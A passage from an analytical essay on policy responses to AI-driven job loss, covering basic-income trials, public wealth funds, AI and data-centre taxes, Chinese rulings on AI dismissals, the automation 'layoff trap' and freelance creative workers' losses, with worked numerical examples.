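Van Parijs replies that jobs are a scarce resource. Suppose ten people can do a certain kind of work but there are only six jobs, each of which pays $50,000 a year, and any of the ten would do the work for $35,000. Each of the six who get jobs receives an extra $15,000 a year because the jobs are scarce. Sharing that $90,000 among all ten would give each of them $9,000, and a surfer who never applies leaves a job for someone else.

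This reply works when employers are turning people away, but it is weaker when care homes can't fill their posts, because the surfer who doesn't take a job then leaves work undone. AI could create a shortage of jobs in some occupations and a shortage of workers in others at the same time. The objection is also weaker against a UBI funded from land or capital than against one funded by taxing nurses' wages.

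### What the trials found

In the OpenResearch trial in the United States, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) tracked participants through surveys, official records and a phone app. They report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and that their income, excluding the payments, was about $2,000 a year lower. Their payments were $11,400 a year larger, so their total income was still about $9,400 a year higher.

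Recipients spent more, mostly on everyday goods and services. They were no more likely to earn a degree, although younger recipients may have pursued more education. Their well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group. Vivalt and colleagues call the reduction in work moderate, and found no sign that recipients made up for it with other productive activities.

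Germany's basic income pilot, which the non-profit Mein Grundeinkommen ran with economists, paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. All of them lived alone and were aged 21 to 40. They kept working about 40 hours a week, much like the comparison group, but were more satisfied with their lives. The pilot had so few recipients that it could have missed a fall in working hours as small as the American one.

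Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years from 2017, according to *Universal Basic Income* (2019). The sum was close to the basic unemployment benefit, so the main change was that people kept it when they found work. In the second year they worked 78 days on average, about six more than the comparison group. But Finland tightened the rules for ordinary benefits in 2018, which mostly affected the comparison group, so the payment may not explain the whole difference. Recipients also reported better well-being.

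Growiec and colleagues conclude from trials like these that UBI has limited adverse effects on work and improves well-being and income security. The American results fit the claim about work better than the claim about lasting well-being.

None of these trials can show what a permanent national scheme would do. Three years of the American payments came to $36,000, while a permanent UBI at the same rate would give a 25-year-old $480,000 by the age of 65. Some people who would never leave a career for three years of payments might leave one for a lifetime of payments. A short trial can also exaggerate how much a UBI would reduce work, since it gives people a reason to take time off while the money lasts.

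The trials were also too small to change wages, rents or prices. If everyone had an extra $12,000, employers might have to pay more for unpleasant jobs and landlords might charge more. Recipients also didn't pay the higher taxes that a national scheme would need. Ontario's trial was meant to pay 4,000 people for three years, but a new provincial government cancelled it early. People will not plan their lives around a UBI that they expect the next government to abolish.

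The participants also differed from people displaced by AI. Pathways to Work, a US government review of evidence, gives the design of the OpenResearch study a high rating and records that 58% of its participants had jobs. Their average household income was $29,000, according to the University of Toronto, so the payment raised their income substantially. For a displaced lawyer, it would replace a small part of a salary. The fall in working hours would matter less if AI made jobs scarce, because someone who stopped looking would leave a job open for another applicant.

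### Accounts, funds and shares in AI companies

**Universal basic capital** gives everyone an ownership stake in productive assets, through a personal account or a public fund. Alaska's public fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Several proposals would create a similar national fund from shares in AI companies.

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. According to the passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would hold long-term investments in both AI companies and firms that use AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". OpenAI leaves open how the fund would be financed, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Gardels reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief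 executive, has elsewhere suggested that companies above a certain value hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. If the fund received and kept all these shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 28.

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, that would give the public a 50% stake. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports his estimate that the resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay everyone $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says the money could also go to housing and other public needs. Industry supporters of a public stake have discussed 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). At the valuation and dividend rate in Sanders's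 estimate, a 5% stake would pay each person about $100 a year.

Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie the public's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. Holding shares in firms that use AI reduces this risk but does not remove it. Even Sanders's dividend would pay only about $1,000 a year, or 2% of a $50,000 salary.

Timing is a worse problem for accounts, because they take decades to grow. Suppose the government puts $5,000 into an account for every worker today, and the money earns 5% a year after inflation. A clerk who loses a $50,000 job in two years will have about $5,500, or less than six weeks' pay. Even at an extraordinary 20% a year, she would have $7,200, less than eight weeks' pay. A 25-year-old who leaves the account alone for 40 years at 5% will have about $35,000. To give the clerk a year's salary in two years at the same 5% return, the government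 would have to deposit more than $45,000 today.

One way to pay sooner is to let people draw on savings they already have. In *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025) propose helping households, especially those with little capital, to save more. In countries where households already save a lot, they would let people withdraw part of their savings early, perhaps a third, but only after the government had declared a period of serious, prolonged unemployment. Early withdrawal could help self-employed people, whom unemployment insurance often leaves out. It does little for people with no savings, and those who use it have less left for retirement. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues present it as an addition to other support.

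Their paper also simulates costs. If AI adds at least 1% of GDP a year to growth, paying ordinary unemployment benefits would not worsen the budget of any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, even with unemployment 20 percentage points higher. Paying $1,000 a month to the whole workforce is much harder, especially for the OECD's poorer members. In the United States, which has about 170 million people in the labour force, it would cost around $2 trillion a year. The result for ordinary benefits is optimistic because it assumes that the extra growth is taxed at the usual rate in the country that lost the jobs.

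### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic, in its June 2026 framework, matches policies to the unemployment rate:

- **Around 5%.** The government would make the investment accounts it now opens for newborns permanent, then extend them to young adults entering work, to workers in exposed occupations and eventually to all working-age adults. Shares in AI companies could help fund them, and people could withdraw money to retrain or move. Wage insurance, sectoral training and tax credits for firms that redeploy their staff also belong here.
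- **Around 10%.** Unemployment insurance would last longer automatically. People who had used up their benefits, or had searched for some time without finding a first job, would receive monthly payments for basic needs.
- **Above historical peaks.** Long-term income support would replace temporary help. Anthropic lists UBI, public wealth funds and worker ownership as possibilities but does not yet endorse any of them.

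Anthropic admits that the accounts cannot cushion job losses that happen soon, so it argues for opening them early. It also expects to phase out some of the earlier measures if work becomes permanently scarce, because those measures tie income more closely to having a job.

The weak point is that payments to people who never found a first job begin only at around 10% unemployment, and the fall in hiring of young people hardly moves the overall rate. A graduate shut out of an occupation exposed to AI today would have to wait for payments until unemployment rose that high across the economy. Anthropic sets no thresholds for the other signals it wants governments to watch.

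Anthropic's proposal for long-term displacement is more persuasive. It would move benefits toward a common floor the longer they last, because paying people in proportion to their old wages for years is hard to defend as fair or affordable. Suppose the floor is $400 a week. The lawyer who gets $800 under the Wyden bill would see that benefit fall by $100 every three months, reaching $400 after a year. The cleaner, who would have received $361, would get $400 from the start.

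A floor that stops when people find work has to stay below the cleaner's old pay of $481 a week, but people would keep a UBI when they took a job. Anthropic sees the floor as a step towards a scheme like UBI.

### What AI companies stand to gain

AI companies have an interest in these plans beyond concern for displaced workers. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial stake in whether it limits the release of an OpenAI model. Similarly, Tom's Hardware reports that AMD and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for export licences, so the government earns more if it allows more sales.

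In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A public stake of a few percent could also head off a demand for a half stake. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill. Anthropic writes that it is willing to pay its fair share but does not name an amount.

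These concerns are a reason to look closely at the size of any stake and at who votes its shares, though they don't make the proposals wrong. Sanders would have an independent commission use its position to block company decisions that hurt the public. A fund with no votes would avoid some of the conflict of interest, but would give the public no say. Research funded by AI companies has not always produced findings that suit them. According to the University of Toronto, OpenAI supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million paid out in the OpenResearch trial. The results disappointed many supporters of UBI. OpenAI has since awarded grants to 14 independent projects that build on or challenge its April proposals, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

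### If AI could do all essential work

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies in a model of an economy where AI keeps improving. Output *Y* depends on physical capital *K*, which includes computers and robots, and on cognitive work, which people (*H*) or AI can do:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

As long as some essential tasks need people, human work stays scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. Once AI can do all of them, cognitive work becomes plentiful and physical capital becomes the bottleneck. The share of income going to wages then falls towards zero. The share paid for AI software may surge early on, but it also falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers, robots and other equipment. Ownership is already very concentrated. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, is about 0.42 for US incomes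 before redistribution and above 0.9 for holdings of public shares.

If the model is right, a public fund could be wrong to hold shares in AI developers in the long run, unless the developers also own the data centres. A fund with broad holdings would be safer.

Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital because it spreads ownership of capital. A UBI funded by taxes on capital can spread income just as widely, but owners keep their capital and have reasons to move it abroad or lobby against increases. The payment also has to rise with income from capital. If the economy grew by 10% a year and the UBI stayed fixed, its value relative to average income would halve in about seven years.

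Under basic capital, people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. This conflicts with Anthropic's plan to let people draw on their accounts. Stakes that people cannot sell suit a permanent fall in wages, while savings they can spend suit a change of occupation.

The model shows the direction of each effect but not its size, and it measures inequality rather than hardship. On its main measure, a UBI has no effect until someone is taxed to pay for it, because adding $12,000 to every income leaves the gaps between people unchanged. But the $12,000 would still keep a clerk with no other income out of destitution.

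### Whether cheap goods could replace redistribution

Some optimists think AI will make goods so cheap that large redistribution becomes unnecessary. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who rejects UBI, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that a lower price is as good as a pay rise for everyone who buys the product. OpenAI also counted lower costs among the benefits of AI in its April proposals, but it proposed a wealth fund as well.

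Suppose a household spends $16,000 a year on housing and $24,000 on everything else, and AI cuts the price of everything else by three quarters. The household's costs fall from $40,000 to $22,000. A clerk with these costs whose pay has dropped from $50,000 to $40,000 is much better off than before. If she loses all her pay, she still needs $22,000 from another source, although supporting her costs the government little more than half as much as it would have before prices fell.

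The saving would be smaller if housing became more expensive. Growiec and colleagues note that the supply of land is generally fixed and that returns to land have grown significantly in recent decades. If rents rose by half while other prices fell, the household would need $30,000. Prices would also take years to fall, but a clerk's wages stop in the month she loses her job.

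## Who should pay, and whether to slow automation

A government could pay for unemployment benefits, training courses, guaranteed jobs and basic incomes by charging the employers who automate, the companies that develop AI, the owners of capital or taxpayers in general. Charging employers or developers would also make AI more expensive, which could slow job losses.

### Three principles for sharing the cost

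One principle is that whoever causes a loss should pay for it, which gives employers a reason to take the loss into account. In the earlier example, an insurer saves $5,000 a year by replacing a clerk paid $50,000 with software that costs $45,000, but the clerk loses $10,000, so an insurer that had to make up that loss would keep the clerk.

But it isn't always clear who caused a job loss. Suppose a new insurer uses AI for all its claims from the day it opens and takes half the customers of an older company that hasn't automated anything. The older company then lays off 100 clerks. A layoff tax, one of the charges on employers listed in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), would hit the older company and help its rival. Employers could also avoid the tax by leaving posts empty, which already seems to be the main way young people lose work to AI. The software's developer also contributed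 to the layoffs, but it sells the same product to firms that use it to help their staff.

Another principle is that whoever gains should pay. Who gains from the insurer's software depends on competition. If insurers compete hard for customers, most of the savings go into lower premiums. If only one developer sells software good enough for the job, it can raise its price until the insurer saves almost nothing. If the insurer has few rivals, its shareholders keep the money. A government rarely knows in advance how the gains will be split, and some of the companies that gain have no profits to tax. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, partly because they sell the infrastructure that AI runs on, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in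 2025.

Charging those who can afford it avoids these problems, because no one has to work out who caused the job losses or who gained from them. If job loss is bad luck whose cost a society should share, as the insurance argument holds, a surgeon should help pay for displaced clerks even if she objects that she has never replaced anyone with software. Healthy people pay towards the treatment of the sick for the same reason.

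This principle fits general support best, since the cook and the graduate need help as much as the clerk. Applying it also means adjusting taxes as income shifts. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali. If AI moves income from wages to capital and taxes stay the same, a government will have less revenue to support more people.

### Who bears a tax

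The company that hands over a tax may not be the one that ends up poorer. Suppose a government charges AI companies 3% of their revenue, so the developer of the $45,000 claims software owes $1,350. The developer can accept a smaller profit or raise its price. For a small tax, the buyer's share is roughly:

Buyer's share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which the amount sold or bought changes when the price changes by 1%. If developers would cut supply by 2% when the price they receive falls by 1%, and insurers would cut purchases by 1% when the price they pay rises by 1%, the insurer bears two thirds of the tax, or $900, and the developer bears $450. The split would be the same if the law made the insurer, not the developer, pay the tax office. The insurer may recover its $900 from policyholders, or from its remaining staff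 through smaller raises.

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that the cost of a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, can spread across the whole economy because firms use AI to make other things. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, adds that taxes on chips, electricity and data centres build up through the supply chain. If a 3% tax applied to each sale from a data centre to an AI company, from the AI company to a software firm, and from the software firm to an insurer, the computing power could cost the insurer 9.3% more. A single company that ran the data centre and supplied both the model and the software would pay the tax only once.

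One way to limit this is to tax the AI services that households buy for themselves and exempt those that firms use in production. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, argue that sensible AI taxes need this distinction. A household would pay the tax on its chatbot subscription, but a bakery would not pay it on its ordering software. Such a tax would raise money without slowing the automation of jobs, since employers would not pay it.

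Taxes on capital can also fall on workers. If investors respond by building fewer factories and data centres, workers have less equipment and may earn less. Gordon and Patel still prefer higher taxes on capital income in general to a special tax on AI, because much of the gain from AI is likely to go to capital, which US law taxes more lightly than labour. They cite budget projections in which AI reduces federal debt most when workers lose their jobs and the savings go to owners. A tax on windfall profits would leave investment intact, but they warn that such profits are hard to capture and that the tax may not raise much revenue for years.

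### What employers owe in China

American states have mostly asked employers for notice and information. Chinese courts and arbitration panels have ruled that replacing a worker with AI does not in itself justify dismissal.

In the best-known case, a worker surnamed Zhou joined a technology company in 2022 to check the output of AI models, earning 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When AI models took over the checking, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month. He refused, and the company ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation. An arbitration panel, a district court and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court all found the dismissal unlawful, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Jungco (2026), in *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*, puts Zhou's compensation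 at more than 260,000 yuan, presumably on top of the company's offer, since that offer was larger.

Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances" that makes the contract impossible to carry out. The Hangzhou court held that adopting AI was not such a change, and that offering the worker another job at 40% less pay was not reasonable. A Beijing arbitration panel reached a similar result in the case of Liu, who collected map data by hand from 2009 until his employer switched to AI. The panel reasoned that the company had chosen the technology to stay competitive and had shifted the risk of that choice onto its employee.

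Companies can still automate under the principle that whoever causes the loss should pay. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) reports that a Hangzhou court suggested companies retrain staff or move them to reasonable alternative jobs. A company that can do neither has to pay more to dismiss them.

The reasoning is less convincing as a case for treating AI differently from other business changes. The Hangzhou court gave mergers and relocations as typical examples of a major change, but companies choose to merge or relocate just as they choose to adopt AI. Liu would have been no better off if a merger had closed his division. The rulings also protect only people who already have contracts. A company that expects to pay heavily when it replaces a worker may hire fewer people, which would hurt graduates most.

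### Levies on AI use and data centres

In the United States, a House bill from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee would tax large AI companies on either the value of their tokens or their AI revenue, whichever raised more (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would be 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue when unemployment is at or below 5%, and both would rise if unemployment were higher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models.

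In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026), Casar argues that the country may need a mass employment programme and that a tax on AI can pay for it. The starting rate of 3% would pay for only a small programme. If AI companies had taxable revenue of $200 billion a year (an invented figure), it would raise $6 billion, enough for 100,000 jobs at $60,000 each. A million jobs would need a rate of 30%. The rate would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI, so it would depend more on how many people need work than on whether AI displaced them.

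A 3% tax would also do little to slow automation. Even if the developer passed on the whole tax, the claims software would cost $46,350, and the insurer would still save $3,650 by replacing the clerk. Gordon and Patel write that raising revenue and slowing automation "pull in opposite directions". The tax would have to exceed about 11% to save the clerk's job, and it would then raise nothing from the sale because the insurer wouldn't buy the software.

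Senator Wyden would tax data centres. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) describes a tax on operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate". It would exempt small local operators, internet infrastructure and the small in-house data centres of companies that do not sell computing services. All but the largest companies would owe less on data centres with older equipment, because the tax is aimed at the build-up of the last few years. For example, if a fifth of a centre's assets dated from before 2024, its tax would fall by a fifth.

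The hard part is taxing a company that uses its own data centres, because that use produces no receipts to tax. The staff would estimate what the largest companies' data centres ought to earn by adding up part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as wages and electricity, and a profit margin. The company would pay tax on that figure or on its actual receipts, whichever was larger. If those costs came to $1 billion a year and the margin were 20%, a company taxed at 3% would owe at least $36 million. The rule would also reduce the advantage a company gains by doing everything itself.

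The proposal would also end several tax breaks for new data centres, including the right to deduct the full cost of equipment at once. The Senate Finance Committee added research tax credits to the list when Wyden released draft text in October. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that experts of different political views repeatedly raise neutrality, the idea that the tax code should not favour some investments over others. Neutrality supports removing a subsidy that only data centres receive, but not denying them a deduction that other businesses keep.

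The staff expect the tax to fall mainly on "those causing the data center boom and most able to pay", which appeals to two of the principles at once. But those who cause the boom do not necessarily cause job losses. Under the tax, a centre that streams films would owe as much as one that processes insurance claims. The tax is a closer fit for the burdens that data centres place on their neighbours. Virginia has a narrower version that keeps its incentives for building data centres but adds a surtax on the electricity they use, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026).

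The Wyden tax is a reasonable but modest source of money for displaced workers. At an assumed rate of 3%, it would raise $9 billion a year from $300 billion in receipts, enough to cover the increase in unemployment benefits in Wyden's other bill for about 1.3 million people like the clerk. Senator Mark Warner's bill would instead use temporary tax changes for AI data centres to fund five years of training and job placement. Its priority groups include recent graduates as well as dislocated workers (summarised in PolicyRisk's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026)).

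### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that even a planner who cared only about company profits, and not about displaced workers, would slow automation. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff reduces spending on its own products and on its rivals'.

Suppose ten identical firms each employ one worker at $60,000 a year, and AI can do the work for $40,000. A displaced worker recovers 60% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, so spending falls by $24,000. The ten firms share that fall equally, at $2,400 each. In the model, this is how one firm's yearly profit changes:

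| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its worker | $0 | −$21,600 |
| This firm automates | +$17,600 | −$4,000 |

A firm is $17,600 better off automating than holding back, whatever the others do. So all ten automate, and each ends up $4,000 a year worse off than if none had. The workers lose too. The owners could foresee this and agree not to automate, but each would then gain by breaking the agreement.

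The general rule is short. Write *s* for the saving per job, *N* for the number of firms, *w* for the wage, η for the share of lost pay that workers recover, and λ for the share of their income that they spend with these firms. The spending lost per job is:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

A firm automates if *s* is greater than ℓ/*N*. If every job is equally easy to automate, all the firms lose by automating when *s* is less than ℓ. More competition makes the trap worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage, whereas a monopolist would bear all of it.

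Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated job can fully correct the problem. The right rate is the part of the loss that falls on rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), or $21,600 in the example. A firm that automated alone would then lose $4,000, so no firm would automate. A tax on profits would not change the choice, because automating would still be profitable. At 30%, the gain would fall from $17,600 to $12,320. A basic income would not change the choice either, because people would receive it whether or not firms automated.

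The example assumes that workers spend all their income with these ten firms. If they spent less than about 83% of it there, the firms would gain from automating together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that other industries would lose the rest of the spending, so a model of a single industry understates the harm. They also find a milder trap when each job is harder to automate than the one before. With one set of illustrative values, including a very large number of firms, companies automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their joint profits.

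A bigger weakness is that the $40,000 each firm pays for AI disappears from the model. In reality it becomes income for the developer's staff, suppliers and shareholders. If they spent just over a tenth of it with the ten firms, the firms would no longer lose.

The losses are also monetary, while the firms still make as many goods as before. Prices fall until everything sells, so people who keep their jobs can buy more with the same pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede a related point, that their measure understates what consumers gain when AI also raises output.

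Support for displaced workers can also shrink the trap. If workers recovered 80% of their lost pay instead of 60%, the lost spending would be $12,000 per job, and each firm would gain $8,000 when all of them automated. Wage insurance could achieve this if the money came from people who would otherwise have saved it. Firms break even when workers recover two thirds of their lost pay, so in this example raising recovery from 60% to two thirds would help profits as much as a tax that stops all automation.

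The trap may be real in a severe case, where many industries shed staff at once and few people find new work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be a sign of it, and that displacement has not yet reached the scale needed to cause the trap. They also warn that a country that taxed automation when others did not could drive it abroad.

### Workers who cannot borrow, and workers who gain

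Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi give another efficiency argument in *Inefficient automation* (2025). As Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas summarise it, firms automate too much because they ignore the hardship of displaced workers who can't borrow while they look for new work. A clerk who will earn a decent wage again in two years may still lose her home before then. The argument applies even to a single firm with no rivals. It is more persuasive today than the layoff trap because it requires only that some workers have little in savings, and many do. But the obvious remedy is to give the clerk money or a low-interest loan. Slowing automation is the better response only if the government can't get help to her in time.

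Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find that taxes can leave every worker better off without slowing AI. Their model has three groups of workers. AI replaces the work of some, such as translators and routine coders. Others, such as nurses and managers, use AI without helping to build it, and their pay grows in line with the economy. The pay of engineers and others who can build AI grows faster than the economy. The government taxes the engineers and gives the money to the people whose pay AI has cut.

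Suppose AI raises an engineer's pay from $100,000 to $160,000 and cuts the pay of three clerks from $50,000 to $40,000 each. A tax of about 19% on the engineer's new salary raises $30,000, which restores the clerks' old incomes and leaves the engineer $30,000 ahead. If the government only wants to keep the clerks at their old incomes, the tax rate rises at first and later falls, because engineers' pay keeps growing after the total owed to the clerks stops growing. If it wants all workers to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising.

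If one company controls AI, its profits are at first too small to cover the clerks' losses, so a tax on them would have to be combined with a tax on engineers. The gain principle therefore implies that some highly paid employees should pay, as well as companies and shareholders.

The result depends on the simplifying assumption that people work the same amount whatever the tax. In practice, engineers could work less or move abroad. The model also has no unemployment, because clerks who lose one job move to another at lower pay. The result shows that the gains can cover the losses, but not that a government could collect and distribute them this neatly.

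### When slowing is better than paying

Parr would embrace automation if the people whose livelihoods it destroys get new opportunities for work. The strongest support for that view is the cost of delay. Delaying the software in the earlier Kaldor-Hicks example by a year would give up $10 million in savings to spare 100 workers $4 million in losses. It would be cheaper to introduce the software on time and compensate the workers in full, even if a quarter of the money raised went on administration. Consumers, including poor and unemployed people, would bear much of the cost of a delay through higher prices.

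Automation does more harm than good when the software saves less than the workers lose, as with the insurer that saves $5,000 while its clerk loses $10,000. In that case, it is best if the insurer doesn't buy the software. A general tax on AI is a clumsy way to achieve this because it also discourages the software that saves $10 million. It is better to remove the taxes that favour machines. A US employer pays 7.65% in payroll tax on top of wages, so a clerk on $50,000 costs $53,825. The employer therefore gains by replacing the clerk with software priced at $52,000, even though the software costs more than the clerk's salary. Taxing capital and labour at similar rates would prevent such replacements, and it would be a good idea even if AI displaced nobody.

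Slowing automation is also better when support can't keep up with job losses. Unemployment offices struggled to handle claims during the pandemic, and a country that lost several million office jobs in a year might fail to pay people on time or find jobs they could retrain for. A delay would give it time to prepare, which money alone can't do. When only a few hundred workers lose their jobs, paying them during the transition is usually cheaper than delaying the software. In the $10 million example, a ninety-day delay costs about $2.5 million, while the workers' losses over the same period come to about $1 million.

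A longer phase-in also lets some people leave when they choose. If 15% of 100 clerks retire or change jobs each year, 39 will have left after three years, without any dismissals. But this protects current staff partly by not hiring replacements, which hurts the people who would have been hired, already the group losing most. A government that slows automation should therefore also help people looking for a first job.

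None of these conditions clearly holds across the US economy today, where unemployment is 4.0% and there are few signs of mass layoffs. For now, the case for paying displaced workers is stronger than the case for slowing automation, and GovAI notes that overreacting to fears of job loss could waste resources. But an automation tax takes time to design and pass, so a government could prepare one in advance that would begin only if automation displaced more workers than the benefit system could support. The triggers could include hiring and long-term unemployment among young people, as well as the overall unemployment rate.

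Such a tax should also expire. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, find that the best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced workers retire and new ones choose their occupations knowing what machines can do. This fits the view that older workers, who could not have foreseen AI, have the strongest claim to protection. But the finding assumes that new workers can tell which jobs will last, which is much harder with AI than it was with robots.

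## Whether job loss in creative work is a different problem

The claims clerk in the earlier examples has an employer, a salary and a last day at work. Many illustrators, translators and actors have none of these, and AI models learned to do their work partly from things they had already made. Many people therefore think the loss of creative jobs needs its own policies. The **parity argument** is that the loss of creative jobs raises the same policy questions as job loss in any other occupation.

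### The parity argument

Suppose an illustrator and a call-centre worker both lose their work to AI. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The illustrator and the call-centre worker lose the same kinds of thing, such as income, the market value of a skill, and recognition from others.
2. Claims to support rest on losses like these, and what the worker made is irrelevant.
3. No other difference between the two affects how much support society owes them.
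4. So job loss in creative work raises the same policy questions as other job loss.

An early version appeared after the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which was partly about AI. Like Parr, the Prindle Institute's *"Technological Unemployment" and the Writers' Strike* presents losing a job to new technology as bad luck, and it compares the loss to a natural disaster. Society can respond afterwards with unemployment insurance and help finding work, or prepare in advance with something like a basic income. The argument does not depend on the victims being writers, and the essay ends by extending its lesson to "any livelihood". It supports the second premise but does not address whether writers have a further claim that other workers lack.

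Dean (2023), in *AI is not the real enemy of artists*, suggests that if creative expression has value in itself, it is worse for AI to replace artists than for machines to replace farm labourers. Yet most of his remedies, such as a basic income and a shorter working week, would help farm labourers just as much. Someone can therefore believe that art is special and still want the same support for everyone.

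### What AI has cost creative workers

The best evidence on creative workers' losses comes from online platforms where clients hire freelancers by the job. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest platforms, until April 2023. After the release of ChatGPT, writers and editors got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, compared with freelancers in less affected occupations. Freelancers in design and art had almost the same losses after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The average freelancer made only about $200 a month on the platform, so a 5.2% loss was around $10 a month.

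Other studies found larger effects. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research by Demirci and colleagues in which job postings fell by 21% for writing and coding, compared with more manual work, and by 17% for image creation. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers until March 2026. Contracts in translation, the most exposed work, fell by 7.0% relative to unexposed work, and by 9.6% in the last four quarters. The losses are probably larger, because the data exclude freelancers who closed their accounts. The exposure scores also cover only language models, so photographers and music producers count as almost unexposed. If image and music generators took work from them too, the comparison understates translators' losses.

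Siddiq and Zhang also found that clients in the most exposed work now give less weight to skill. Compared with unexposed work, freelancers' self-descriptions, education and work history, and reputation together became 7.8% less important in predicting who got contracts, while price became slightly more important. A translator with twenty years of good reviews has lost part of their advantage over a beginner who charges less, much as a clerk's knowledge of claims is worth less once software can supply it.

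Hui and colleagues found that the best freelancers were no safer than the rest and may have lost more. In American payroll records, by contrast, experience seems to have protected older employees. This may be because experienced employees know their firm's customers and systems, whereas a client who buys a single article sees only the article. If so, freelance programmers are as vulnerable as freelance writers.

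The most recent figures come from Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if clients keep hiring freelancers who use AI. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork postings overall, while video and animation gained ground. The losses since then cut across the line between creative and other work. Comparing the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, their figures imply these changes in each category's share of all postings:

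| Type of work | Change in share of postings |
|---|---|
| Data extraction | −44% |
| Content writing | −31% |
| Data entry and transcription | −22% |
| Art and illustration | −11% |
| Video and animation | +16% |

A category can lose share just because others grow, so these figures do not show how many jobs disappeared. But they give no sign that creative workers as a group are doing worse than data-entry workers. Interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, reported in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), also suggest little difference between creative workers and developers. Of the 11 people in design and media, 7 thought AI was replacing human work, as did 5 of the 9 developers. One designer said AI now takes fifteen minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days.

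Translators have been losing work for longer than other creative workers. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment was lower where more people used Google Translate. According to the Financial Times article *How AI has de-skilled translation*, translators' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak.

Most of the evidence on other creative workers comes from surveys by organisations that represent them and campaign for new laws, and members who have lost work are more likely to reply. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* reports that 43% of literary translators and 37% of illustrators said AI had reduced their earnings. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) covers a survey answered by about 600 of a British association's 3,000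 members. The same photographers reported a 10% rise in income over the year.

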